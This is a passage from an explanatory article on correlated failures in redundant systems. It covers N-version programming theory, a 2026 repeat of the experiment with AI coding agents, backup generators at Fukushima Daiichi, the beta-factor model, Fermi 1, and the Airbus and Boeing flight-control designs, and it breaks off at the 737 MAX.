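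Experiments like these can show that programs don't fail independently, but they cannot confirm independence for the most reliable systems. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, give an example in which each version fails about once in 100,000 hours. If two such versions were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, engineers who tested them for 100 years would probably still not see a joint failure.

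### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown mathematically why programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. Eckhardt and Lee imagined all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and defined θ(x) as the proportion that fail on input x. Later writers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

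Suppose two teams each produce a program at random from this population. Because the teams work separately, the chance that both programs fail on a particular input x is:

θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

For any one input, then, the failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

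P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and E[θ] is the chance that a single program fails. The first term is therefore the estimate that assumes independence, and the second is the error in that estimate. A variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In practice some inputs are nearly always harder than others, so on average two such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

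Suppose that half of all versions fail on 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. A single version then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.005², or 0.0025%, of inputs. The true figure is 1% × ½ × ½, or 0.25%, a hundred times higher. If one version has failed, the input must be in that 1%, so the chance that the other also fails on it is 50% rather than 0.5%. The same rule applies to the two cameras in fog, where the variance is 2.25%.

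A majority vote would not help with the 1% of hard inputs. Each version is as likely to be wrong as right on them, so the majority of three is also wrong half the time. The group therefore fails on 0.5% of inputs, the same as a single version. If 60% of versions failed on a hard input, the majority of three would be wrong on it about 65% of the time, and adding more versions would raise that figure.

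Voting helps when fewer than half of the versions fail on an input, but it reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for a hypothetical population of programs that failed on two inputs in 10,000 on average. The group needed 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five independent versions would have been enough.

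The theory describes averages over many possible programs, so any particular pair may do better or worse than the average. It is also hard to apply to a new project, because estimating how difficult an input is would require many separately written programs.

### Making the programs differ on purpose

Instead of leaving the differences to chance, a manager can impose them, for example by giving each team a different programming language or a different way of testing. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this case. Each method of development, A or B, has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that a program from each method fails is:

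P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if programs written with the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, when the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than independent programs would. If half of the programs written with method A fail on a certain 1% of inputs, and half of those written with method B fail on a different 1%, one program from each method will never fail together. The camera and the microphone in the earlier example were a milder case of this. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that the same reasoning applies to hardware.

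Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, say that there seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. The correlation was positive in data from the 1986 experiment and negative in data from another, but they call the second case rather contrived. Measuring the correlation in that case took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other, far more than any ordinary project would have.

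A different method can also be a worse one. Suppose 1% of inputs cause half of method A's programs and 60% of method B's programs to fail, although B's programs fail mostly on other inputs that A's programs handle well. A pair with one program from each method fails together on 0.3% of inputs, compared with 0.25% for two programs from method A. Littlewood and colleagues note that, in two-of-three voting, mixing methods can be worse than using a single method even when all the methods produce equally reliable programs.

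### The 2026 repeat with AI coding agents

Coding agents have made it much cheaper to obtain many versions of a program. A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it write, run and correct code. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). They gave the original specification and 15 examples to five agent systems running 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for 69 attempts in all.

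Of these, 48 passed the 200-case entry test. Twelve of the others never delivered the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The 48 programs then ran on a million random inputs.

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', failing on an average of 387 inputs compared with about 702 in 1986. Of the agents' 48 programs, 27 never failed, but the worst failed on 10,469 inputs, slightly more than the worst student program.

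Two or more of the programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This ratio can't be fairly compared with the tenfold excess of 1986, because about three-quarters of the expected joint failures come from the one very bad program, which failed so often that its failures would often coincide with others by chance. Among the Pascal programs alone, there were 419 joint failures, where fewer than three would be expected under independence.

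The Python programs also had 419 joint failures, as did the Rust programs. Since the whole experiment had only 429, these must be almost entirely the same inputs. Changing the language did not help with them, and changing the agent helped only a little. Of the pairs of failing programs from the same agent, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of 158 (55%) from different agents.

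The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, for which a program needs the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. Suppose two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 units to one side of the midpoint between them. All three fit in a circle of radius 1, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of about 5. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 2.

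Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This is plausible for two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say how to measure an angle and the choice matters because precision is limited, as with the cosines in 1986. It does not explain the circle error well, because the specification asks whether the points fit in a circle, and the programs solved a different problem. The models may have learned the same shortcut from overlapping training data, or this piece of geometry may simply be easy to get wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covers only one specification, with one attempt per combination of model and language.

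### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and counted how often a majority failed. The average fell from 387 failures for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Three copies of one program would have shown no improvement, so the differences between the programs reduced failures. The largest number of failures fell from 10,469 for a single program to 419 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

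These averages combine two very different effects, which a calculation from the published figures can separate. The figures fit a simple model in which 18 of the 48 programs share the circle error and fail on the same 419 or so inputs. The error then affects 37.5% of single programs, and it makes a group of three fail on those inputs if at least two of its programs have it. Exactly two programs have the error in 4,590 groups and all three have it in 816, which together make up 31% of all groups. If each of these 5,406 groups fails on 419 inputs and the others never fail, the average is 131 failures per group, which matches the reported result.

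| Calculated from the published figures | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| share affected by the circle error | 37.5% | 31% |
| average failures from the circle error | 157 | 131 |
| average failures from other faults | 230 | almost 0 |
| average failures in total | 387 | 131 |

Voting therefore removed nearly all the failures from faults that few programs shared. Most of those failures came from the one very bad program. Voting removed only about a sixth of the failures from the circle error, which more than a third of the programs made. Larger groups would not have helped much more, since the circle error would still make about 27% of groups of five fail.

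Using a single program written by the agent Codex would have been better than taking a vote, because none of Codex's 11 admitted programs failed on any of the million inputs. But nobody could have known this before the test.

### Several versions or one good one

Even when versions don't fail independently, writing several may still be the best use of a budget, because they only have to fail together less often than the best single program the same money could buy would fail. Les Hatton concluded in 1997, from the available evidence, that several average versions are better than one good one, especially where the consequences of failure would be severe.

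The 1986 data give some support to Hatton's view. The average student program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, so a single program would have had to fail about 17 times less often than average to match the group vote. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, likewise report that versions used together were more reliable on average in the known experiments. But reliability varied widely. Six of the student programs never failed, and some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

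Lui Sha reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he compared spending all of a project's time and money on one program with dividing them among three, and almost always preferred the single program. Knight and Leveson made a similar point in their reply to the critics, saying that hardly any of the university experiments had checked whether the money would have achieved more if spent on better testing or mathematical proof.

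The answer depends on how quickly extra effort improves a single program. Testing tends to bring smaller improvements over time, because early tests find the faults that cause frequent failures, and the remaining faults are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Demonstrating high reliability also takes many tests. To be 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, engineers have to see it succeed about 4,600 times in a row. For a limit of once in 10,000 uses, they need about 46,000 successes in a row.

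A second version may be the cheaper improvement at that point. Littlewood and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which adding a second version prevented about 70% of the first one's failures. The second version may not need to do everything the first does, which would make it cheaper. But a voter and the upkeep of several programs add to the cost. Airbus has used dissimilar software, while Boeing decided against it for the 777.

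Coding agents reduce the cost of extra versions, but they can also help to test and correct a single program, so they do not show that Hatton was right. They do make it easier to find faults before the software enters service by comparing several versions. The circle error would make the vote wrong in 5,406 groups of three programs. In 4,590 of these, one program does not have the error, so the programs would disagree, which would alert an engineer who compared their results. In the other 816, about 5% of all possible groups, all three programs would agree on the wrong answer, so the engineer would get no warning. An engineer who investigated the disagreements could correct the error in every program, and a single corrected program might then be almost as reliable as the vote.

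## Safety equipment at nuclear plants: Fukushima Daiichi and Fermi 1

Copies of a machine, unlike copies of a program, usually fail at different times, so an identical spare generator can be worth having. But generators on one site are exposed to the same weather, stand on the same ground and are often in the same basements. In 2011, a single flood at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant left 12 of the 13 emergency generators unusable, even though they were of two types.

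### The loss of emergency power at Fukushima Daiichi

Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, had six reactors, Units 1–6. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March, Units 1–3 were running and Units 4–6 were shut down for refuelling and inspection. The running reactors shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, and most of the equipment that removes this heat needs electricity. The earthquake had cut off all outside power, so emergency diesel generators started in all six units, as designed.

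Each unit at Fukushima Daiichi had two emergency diesel generators, and Unit 6 had a third, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). Ten of the 13 were water-cooled and depended on seawater pumps that stood in the open on the shore. The other three, one each at Units 2, 4 and 6, were air-cooled and did not need the pumps.

The plant's sea defences could withstand a tsunami of up to 5.5 metres. They held back the first wave at 15:27, but about ten minutes later a second wave reached 14–15 metres and flooded the site. It disabled the seawater pumps of all six units, so none of the water-cooled generators could keep running. Water also entered the buildings and damaged generators and electrical equipment on the lower floors.

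The air-cooled generators for Units 2 and 4 were on the ground floor of a spent fuel building, and the flood seems to have left them unharmed. But their switchgear, the breakers and panels that connect a generator to the equipment it powers, was in the basement, where the water ruined it. Unit 6's air-cooled generator was higher up in its own building and kept running.

| Generators | Number | What the flood disabled | Usable afterwards |
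|---|---|---|---|
| water-cooled, Units 1–6 | 10 | seawater pumps, and some generators and connections | 0 |
| air-cooled, Units 2 and 4 | 2 | switchgear in the basement | 0 |
| air-cooled, Unit 6 | 1 | nothing essential | 1 |

Both the type of cooling and the location mattered. TEPCO, the plant's operator, reported water 1.5 to 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings of Units 1–4, but less than 1.5 metres around Units 5 and 6. Unit 6's two water-cooled generators still failed because their pumps were on the shore. The air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 could not supply power because the switchgear was in a basement.

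A channel includes a generator, its cooling, its switchgear and the cables to the pumps. The air-cooled generators protected the plant against the loss of seawater cooling, but two of the three channels still had a part below the waterline. Engineers who compared only the generators would have overestimated the plant's protection.

The same thing happened at Fukushima Daini, a nearby plant with four reactors and 12 generators. TEPCO's *The Current Statuses of Unit 1-4 Emergency Diesel Generators (D/G)* reports that the tsunami flooded three generators and left nine dry, but that six of the dry ones were unusable because water had reached their power panels or auxiliary pumps. Fukushima Daini still had some power from the grid, and its reactors did not melt down.

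The surviving generator at Fukushima Daiichi kept Unit 6 supplied, but Unit 5 lost all its alternating current and had only batteries for about 16.5 hours, until workers connected it to Unit 6's generator. Unit 5 could wait that long because its reactor had been shut down for some time and its fuel was producing relatively little heat. The workers used a cross-tie, a power link between units that the plant had added nearly a decade earlier. Whitacre and Bender's simulated proteins could pass spare capacity along a chain in a similar way, but the plant's cross-ties joined units only in pairs, so they could not carry power from Unit 6 to Units 1–4.

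Investigators also had to establish whether the earthquake, rather than the tsunami, had disabled some of the emergency power. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority examined one of Unit 1's two emergency power systems and concluded that flooding was the cause, partly because the voltage dropped to zero at about the time the water reached the turbine building. TEPCO compared the spread of the water with the timing of the power losses and attributed the losses to the tsunami.

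### Cooling without the generators

The reactors also had ways to remove heat without alternating current. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which condensed steam from the reactor in tubes inside a water tank and returned the water by gravity. Units 2 and 3 each had a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. These systems worked differently from electric pumps but still relied on batteries for valves or instruments, and the flood cut off battery power at Units 1, 2 and 4.

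Operators had stopped Unit 1's condenser just before the tsunami, following their procedure for controlling the reactor's pressure. They then lost the instruments that showed whether its valves were open. A protection circuit may also have made matters worse. It was designed to close valves on the condenser's pipes if a pipe broke, but it would also signal them to close if it lost its own battery power. Investigators have not confirmed the final position of these valves. The operators tried twice that evening to restart the condenser, but it did not work.

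The steam-driven pumps did better. The design required them to run for only four hours, but Unit 2's was still running when workers reached it a little over 11 hours after the blackout, and Unit 3's ran for about 20 hours. The pumps delayed the damage, but the fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 eventually melted.

At Unit 1, workers got water into the reactor with a fire engine, through a connection the plant had installed the year before for fighting fires. This is degeneracy in the strict sense, because equipment with another job could cool the reactor under some conditions. But the fire engine could inject water only when the reactor's pressure was below 0.8 megapascals, and on the evening of the blackout it was about 7 megapascals. The first water went in at 04:00, 12.5 hours after the blackout. Radiation readings suggested that the fuel may already have been damaged by 22:00 the previous evening.

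### The beta-factor model

Engineers need to estimate how often backups fail together before an accident happens. The simplest common method is the beta-factor model, which divides each part's failures into two kinds. A fraction β of them come from shared causes and disable every copy at once, and the rest are independent. If each generator fails with probability Q when needed, then to a close approximation:

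P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

Suppose each generator fails 1% of the time and β is 0.1. Shared causes then disable both generators 0.1% of the time. Each generator also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and both do so at once 0.0081% of the time. Both therefore fail about 0.108% of the time, nearly 11 times the 0.01% expected if all their failures were independent.

Adding a third identical generator only reduces the chance that all the generators fail from 0.108% to 0.100%. All three fail independently less than once in a million times, but shared causes still disable them all 0.1% of the time. Keeping two generators and halving β to 0.05 would reduce the chance to about 0.059%. For rare failures, β has almost the same effect as the correlation ρ in the formula for two dependent safeguards.

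The model's weakness is that it treats every shared cause as fatal to every copy. Analysts now usually use a more detailed version, the alpha-factor model, which separately counts the events that disable two parts, three parts and so on. For a pair of parts, β is then approximately:

β ≈ n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ is the number of failure events that disabled one part, and n₂ is the number in which a shared cause disabled both.

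### Failure data from US reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays Idaho National Laboratory to collect these counts. The latest full set, *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), covers events at US plants from 2006 to 2020. Emergency generators failed to start about 153 times from independent causes and once from a shared cause. Dividing 1 by 154 gives a β of 0.65%.

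One joint failure is very little evidence, so the analysts combine it with a starting estimate of about 2%, based on many kinds of equipment. That estimate is equivalent to having already seen 0.47 joint failures among 22.9 events. Adding the generators' own record gives 1.47 joint failures among 177.3 events, or 0.83%. The result would have been about 0.27% with no joint failures in those 15 years and about 1.4% with two.

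| Failure in a pair of parts | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| diesel generators do not start | 0.83% |
| diesel generators fail while taking up their load | 0.56% |
| diesel generators stop while running | 1.38% |
| starting estimate for equipment in general | 2.05% |
| cooling-water intake screens clog in extreme conditions | 15.3% |

The intake screens have by far the highest figure, probably because neighbouring screens filter the same water, so storm debris that reaches one also reaches the others. The pattern seems to extend beyond intake screens. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives starting estimates for environmental causes that are two to three times those for all causes combined.

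The three generator figures rest on only six shared-cause events, which *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates* (Degonish, 2026) lists individually. The analysts count some shared-cause events as only a fraction of a joint failure. For example, when a fault disabled two of one plant's four generators, they counted it as one-sixth of a joint failure because only one of the six possible pairs had failed.

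Degonish estimates that a generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000 attempts. If failures were independent, both generators in a pair would fail about once in 200,000 attempts. Shared causes alone make both fail about once in 52,000 attempts. They therefore account for about four-fifths of joint failures, even though β, the fraction of a generator's failures that come from shared causes, is below 1%.

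The estimate also depends on how the plants test their generators. Engineers have one opportunity per round to discover a fault that disables both generators if they test the pair together, but two if they test them on different days and check the second whenever the first fails. The same number of discoveries therefore implies fewer shared faults when the tests are on different days. US plants generally test on different days, but the records don't state the method for each event. Degonish found that the estimated chance of a joint failure to start varied about 2.5-fold with the assumptions about testing.

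Data for groups of three suggest that a third generator helps more than the simple beta-factor model implies. About 0.27% of failures to start are estimated to disable all three, compared with the 0.83% that disable both generators in a pair. But much of this apparent benefit comes from an assumption. The only such event happened at a plant with two generators, and the analysts assumed a 50% chance that a third would also have failed.

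These figures would not have predicted what happened at Fukushima. The six events came from an inadequate procedure, poor maintenance, a design error, a manufacturing error and two faults inside components, and none came from a flood. Ma and Kvarfordt's rules also exclude failures caused by equipment outside the part's own boundary, so a generator that stopped because pumps on the shore had failed might not count as a generator failure. Ma and Kvarfordt count failures at one reactor at a time, whereas the tsunami disabled generators at six. Analysts therefore have to model floods and shared supplies separately. Ma and colleagues say that Idaho National Laboratory plans a limited study of failures across several reactors.

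The way analysts group components can hide a shared weakness too. The US regulator, the NRC, advises that sufficiently different components should generally not be in the same common-cause group, and that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. This is sensible for faults inside the machines. But if analysts had put Fukushima's air-cooled and water-cooled generators in separate groups, neither group's β would have covered a flood that disabled both, so they would have had to account for the basement explicitly.

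Across all the equipment studied, recorded shared-cause failures at US nuclear plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020, a much larger drop than reactor closures could explain. Analysts most often judged that better maintenance could have prevented the failures. Greater diversity ranked fourth overall among the remedies they named, and third for failures that completely disabled a whole group of equipment.

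Fewer failures also make β harder to estimate, and Ma and colleagues warn that analysts may need a new method. They now prefer starting estimates specific to each type of equipment, which lower the figures for generators and pumps by about 10–70%. They planned to produce the next full set of estimates in 2026, from data for 2011–2025.

### The loose plate at Fermi 1

The beta-factor model covers backups that fail, but a safety device can also cause an accident. This happened on 5 October 1966 at Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium.

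Its designers had considered what would happen if the core melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* explains that cone-shaped guides below the core were meant to spread out molten fuel, making it less likely to collect in one place and restart a nuclear chain reaction. Thin plates of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point, protected the guides from the heat. According to the nuclear engineer Touran (2022), the builders installed the zirconium in 1959 as a precaution against a complete loss of coolant.

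Part of this zirconium came loose (accounts differ on whether it was one plate or two), and the flowing sodium carried it up against the bottom of the core. Touran says it blocked 97% of the flow to two fuel assemblies, which partially melted while the reactor was at about 30% of full power. Radiation alarms sounded and the operators shut the reactor down.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* notes that workers had already measured unusually high sodium temperatures above some assemblies in June and August. The operators suspected a blockage and moved some assemblies to investigate, but they restarted the reactor before anyone had found the loose zirconium.

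When workers repaired the reactor, they did not replace the missing plates, because engineers had since decided that a complete loss of coolant flow was impossible. The plates had therefore added a risk without reducing any other. A safeguard against a very rare accident must itself be extremely reliable. A safeguard that always prevents an accident expected once in 100,000 years still does more harm than good if it causes an equally bad accident once in 10,000 years.

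Fermi 1 is better evidence against careless additions than against redundancy, since the zirconium was a new kind of part in the coolant's path, not a spare for an existing one. The jammed valve between the electric and diesel pumps is similar, because it too can block the flow it is there to protect.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow used Fermi 1 as an example in a broader argument against safety devices. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He called accidents "normal" in systems that make them inevitable, even if they are rare.

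Perrow concluded that extra safeguards can make accidents more likely in systems with two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. The other is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads to the next so quickly that operators have little time to understand it or intervene. Each added safety device creates more possible interactions, and people may take greater risks because they trust it. He thought that society should not build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic. The political scientist Scott Sagan later applied similar reasoning to organisations.

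*Beyond Normal Accidents* accepts much of this argument, including that redundant devices have directly caused accidents, but objects that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Engineers can also simplify a design or remove a hazard. Touran draws lessons of this kind from Fermi 1, recommending coolant inlets that are difficult to block, no parts in the core that can break off and block them, and instruments that detect a blockage early. Only the instruments add equipment. A simple backup can also protect a complicated system, and some plants have one for their reactor protection software.

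Defenders of redundancy can also argue that its benefit is large. With the US figures, one generator fails to start about 2.2 times in 1,000 attempts, but both of a pair fail only about once in 41,000, roughly 90 times less often. To cancel this benefit, the second generator and its connections would have to cause a blackout by themselves about twice in 1,000 attempts, which is unlikely for well-tested equipment. Perrow could reply that such calculations leave out unforeseen interactions. This objection is reasonable for a new design but weaker for equipment with decades of recorded use, because frequent harmful interactions should have shown up by now.

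Fukushima only partly supports Perrow's theory. The valves of Unit 1's condenser fit it well, because a circuit meant to protect against broken pipes could have shut off the cooling during a power failure. The loss of the generators fits less well. Water disabled equipment that stood too low, a simple cause that designers could foresee, and more safeguards on higher ground would have helped.

The cross-tie between Units 5 and 6 was also an added connection, and it restored power to Unit 5, which had none. Workers had to complete the link before it could carry power, so until then a fault in one unit was less likely to spread through it to the other. This separation also delayed the return of power, which was safe only because Unit 5's fuel was producing little heat.

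## Flight-control computers at Airbus and Boeing

A reactor can shut down when its instruments disagree, but an airliner in flight has no equivalent safe state. Its controls must keep working until it lands, and they must not move the wrong way by themselves. Protecting against one of these failures can make the other more likely, because a computer that disconnects at the first sign of a fault will rarely do anything dangerous but will often be unavailable.

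Degeneracy and redundancy matter most in fly-by-wire aircraft, in which electrical signals replace the cables and rods between the pilots and the control surfaces, the movable panels that steer the aircraft. Computers control how far each surface moves. European and American rules require any failure that prevents "continued safe flight and landing" to be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft flying eight hours a day would need 57 years to fly a billion hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate such a low failure rate by testing.

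Briere, Favre and Traverse explain in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (2001) that manufacturers calculate probabilities only for physical faults, such as a broken chip, and assess design errors qualitatively. A calculation that meets the one-in-a-billion target therefore doesn't cover software mistakes like those that made Knight and Leveson's programs fail together.

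### Paired units at Airbus

Five main computers control the pitch and roll of the Airbus A320, which regulators certified in 1988. Two are elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three are spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). The elevators, on the tail, raise or lower the nose, and the ailerons and spoilers, on the wings, bank the aircraft. Any one of the five is enough to fly the aircraft safely.

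Each computer contains two units, each with its own processor, memory and power supply. The command unit calculates how far a surface should move and drives it there. The monitoring unit makes its own calculation and compares it with the command unit's result and the surface's actual position. If the difference stays above a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next one in priority takes over almost immediately.

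The threshold and the delay must be large enough that ordinary differences between sensors don't disconnect healthy computers, but small enough that the computer reacts before a surface can make a harmful movement. Errors below the threshold or shorter than the delay won't cause a disconnection, so engineers also have to check that the aircraft can tolerate them.

Pairing units makes dangerous errors rarer but disconnections more common. If each unit fails once in 10,000 hours, independently of the others, a computer disconnects about once in 5,000 hours, but both its units fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. The chance of all five computers disconnecting in the same hour would be about 3 in 10¹⁹, so a shared cause is far more likely to disable them. To keep the loss of all five below one in a billion hours, shared causes could account for no more than one in 200,000 of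 a computer's disconnections. Shared causes account for about one in 100 failures of the emergency generators at US reactors.

Airbus therefore made the computers different. Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around a Motorola processor, and a separate team at SFENA and Aerospatiale built the SECs around an Intel one. The command and monitoring units in each computer also run different software, so the A320 has four programs. This makes the two units less likely to make the same error and move a surface dangerously. The differences between ELACs and SECs make a single flaw less likely to shut down all five computers. Airbus also put the computers in three places and separated their wiring so that damage to one part of the aircraft would not disable them all, as the flood did to most of the generators at Fukushima Daiichi.

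The ELACs and SECs are degenerate in the strict sense, because both can move the elevators but each has other jobs of its own. They also differ in what they can do after a failure, because Airbus put "normal laws" in one type of computer and only "direct laws" in the other. Under normal laws, the computers interpret a movement of the pilot's stick as a command for a manoeuvre and block dangerous manoeuvres. These laws need measurements from at least two independent sources that agree. After two or three failures, when the computers can no longer compare sources, they switch to direct laws, under which each surface moves in proportion to the stick. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still use mechanical links to move the rudder and the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail.

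Aerospatiale's engineers drew the control laws in a formal graphical language and copied most of that specification directly into the software specification. This avoids translation errors, but programs that correctly follow the same specification will still share any mistake in it. Briere and colleagues list different functional specifications as a difference between ELACs and SECs, but not between the two units of one computer. For the later A340, Airbus generated the primary computers' code automatically, using a different translator for each unit. The Boeing engineer Y. C. Yeh lists the resulting languages as assembly language and PL/M (Yeh (2016), in *Airbus Fly-By-Wire Computers*). Both translators start from the same drawings, although a fault in one translator would probably not affect the other.

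Briere and colleagues describe diversity at Airbus as an additional precaution that does not reduce the effort required on software quality. Some early supporters of N-version programming had proposed that diversity could justify accepting worse programs, but Airbus did not use it that way.

### Three channels of three lanes at Boeing

The 777 was Boeing's first fly-by-wire airliner. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes three primary flight computers, each a channel containing three processors, or "lanes". All nine lanes calculate the same commands. Four other units, called actuator control electronics and mainly analogue, pass the commands to the machinery that moves the control surfaces.

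The comparisons happen at two levels. Within each channel, one lane sends out the results while the other two check it, and any two lanes can exclude a third that disagrees with them. The three channels then exchange their commands, and each selects the middle value. If they calculate elevator angles of 2.0°, 2.1° and 9.0°, the aircraft uses 2.1°. An average would have given 4.4°, allowing one faulty channel to move the elevator much too far.

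The 777's flight-control computers can keep performing their functions after some of their parts fail. Airlines may fly the aircraft for ten days with two of the nine lanes out, provided that the two are in different channels, or for one day with a whole channel out. An A320 computer stops when its two units disagree because it cannot identify the faulty one, whereas a 777 channel can usually identify the faulty lane and keep running.

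The 777 also has simpler modes for more serious failures. In secondary mode, the primary computers still calculate the commands but no longer discourage dangerous manoeuvres. In direct mode, the actuator control electronics take their commands straight from the pilots' controls instead of from the primary computers. The aircraft changes to direct mode automatically if all three primary computers fail, and the pilots can select it with a switch.

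The nine lanes, which Bartley calls identical, have the same function but not all the same hardware. FlightGlobal reports that each of a channel's three lanes uses a different microprocessor. In the online discussion *Ada / Boeing 777*, Garlington (1996) recalled that Boeing used the same source code with three compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. A flaw in one processor or compiler should therefore affect only one lane in each channel, and the other two can outvote it.

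| | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| main digital computers | five, of two types | three, of one type |
| inside each computer | command and monitoring units | three lanes |
| when one part disagrees | the computer disconnects | the other two lanes exclude it |
| processors | different in ELACs and SECs | different in each lane |
| software | four programs | one source code, three compilers |
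| simplest electronic mode | direct laws in digital computers | direct mode in mainly analogue units |

### Why Boeing gave up separate programs

Pilgrim (2002), an engineer at the company that supplied the computers, wrote in the message *Boeing 777* that Boeing originally planned three programs, in C, Ada and PL/M. Bernd, a contributor to a pilots' forum, quotes a passage from *Design Considerations in Boeing 777 Fly-By-Wire Computers* (1998) in which Yeh gave three reasons for the change.

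University experiments found similar errors in separately written programs. This is a good reason not to assume that such programs fail independently, but a second or third program can still help, since voting reduced failures in the 1986 experiment.

Yeh also wrote that, in Boeing's experience, most errors came from requirements that were wrong or that programmers had misinterpreted. This is a strong argument when the requirement is wrong, because three teams that follow it correctly will all produce the same error. It is weaker for misinterpretations, because the teams may not all misread a requirement the same way. Testers can then find the error by comparing the programs, as they usually could with the coding agents' circle error.

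Yeh's remaining reason was that separate development, which required keeping the teams apart, prevented programmers from talking to the engineers writing the requirements. Such conversations can clear up misunderstandings and let programmers point out what the software cannot do. A manager could let each team question the engineers privately, but the engineers' answers would tend to make the programs more alike. Boeing therefore had to choose between fewer errors and errors that were less likely to coincide. Yeh's case for choosing fewer errors rests on Boeing's experience rather than a measured comparison, and it would be hard to test on aircraft that fail so rarely.

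Because all nine lanes share the same source code, a mistake in it could make them all produce the same wrong command, and no vote would detect it. The pilots could still switch to direct mode, which does not depend on that code, but they would first have to recognise the problem. On an A320, the monitoring unit is more likely to catch a coding error in the command unit. Neither design offers much protection against a mistake in the requirements, and such a mistake contributed to a 2008 Airbus accident.

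### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values (spikes). Two minutes later, the flight-control computers pitched the aircraft down, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators.

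The important spikes were in the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift, so the computers lower the nose to prevent this. Here the computers lowered the nose because of false readings, when the aircraft was not close to stalling.

To guard against false readings, the computers compared the values from all three units and normally used the average of two. If one of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. A single short spike therefore had no effect, but if the same unit sent another spike just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as a real measurement.

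Using different makes of air data unit would not have helped, because the other two units were working correctly and the computers already had their values. Taking the middle of the three values, as the 777 does with its radio altimeters, would have excluded the spikes regardless of their timing. The A330's paired command and monitoring units ran different programs, but both programs implemented the same specified algorithm, so neither could correct its flaw.

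The weakness would have been very hard to find by testing. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The investigators never established what caused the spikes. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit could not affect it, and the ATSB accepted that this resolved the problem.

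### The 737 MAX

The system at fault in the Boeing 737 MAX did not compare its sensors, so it had no such algorithm to bypass. The aircraft has mostly conventional mechanical controls, but Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct its handling at high angles of attack. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

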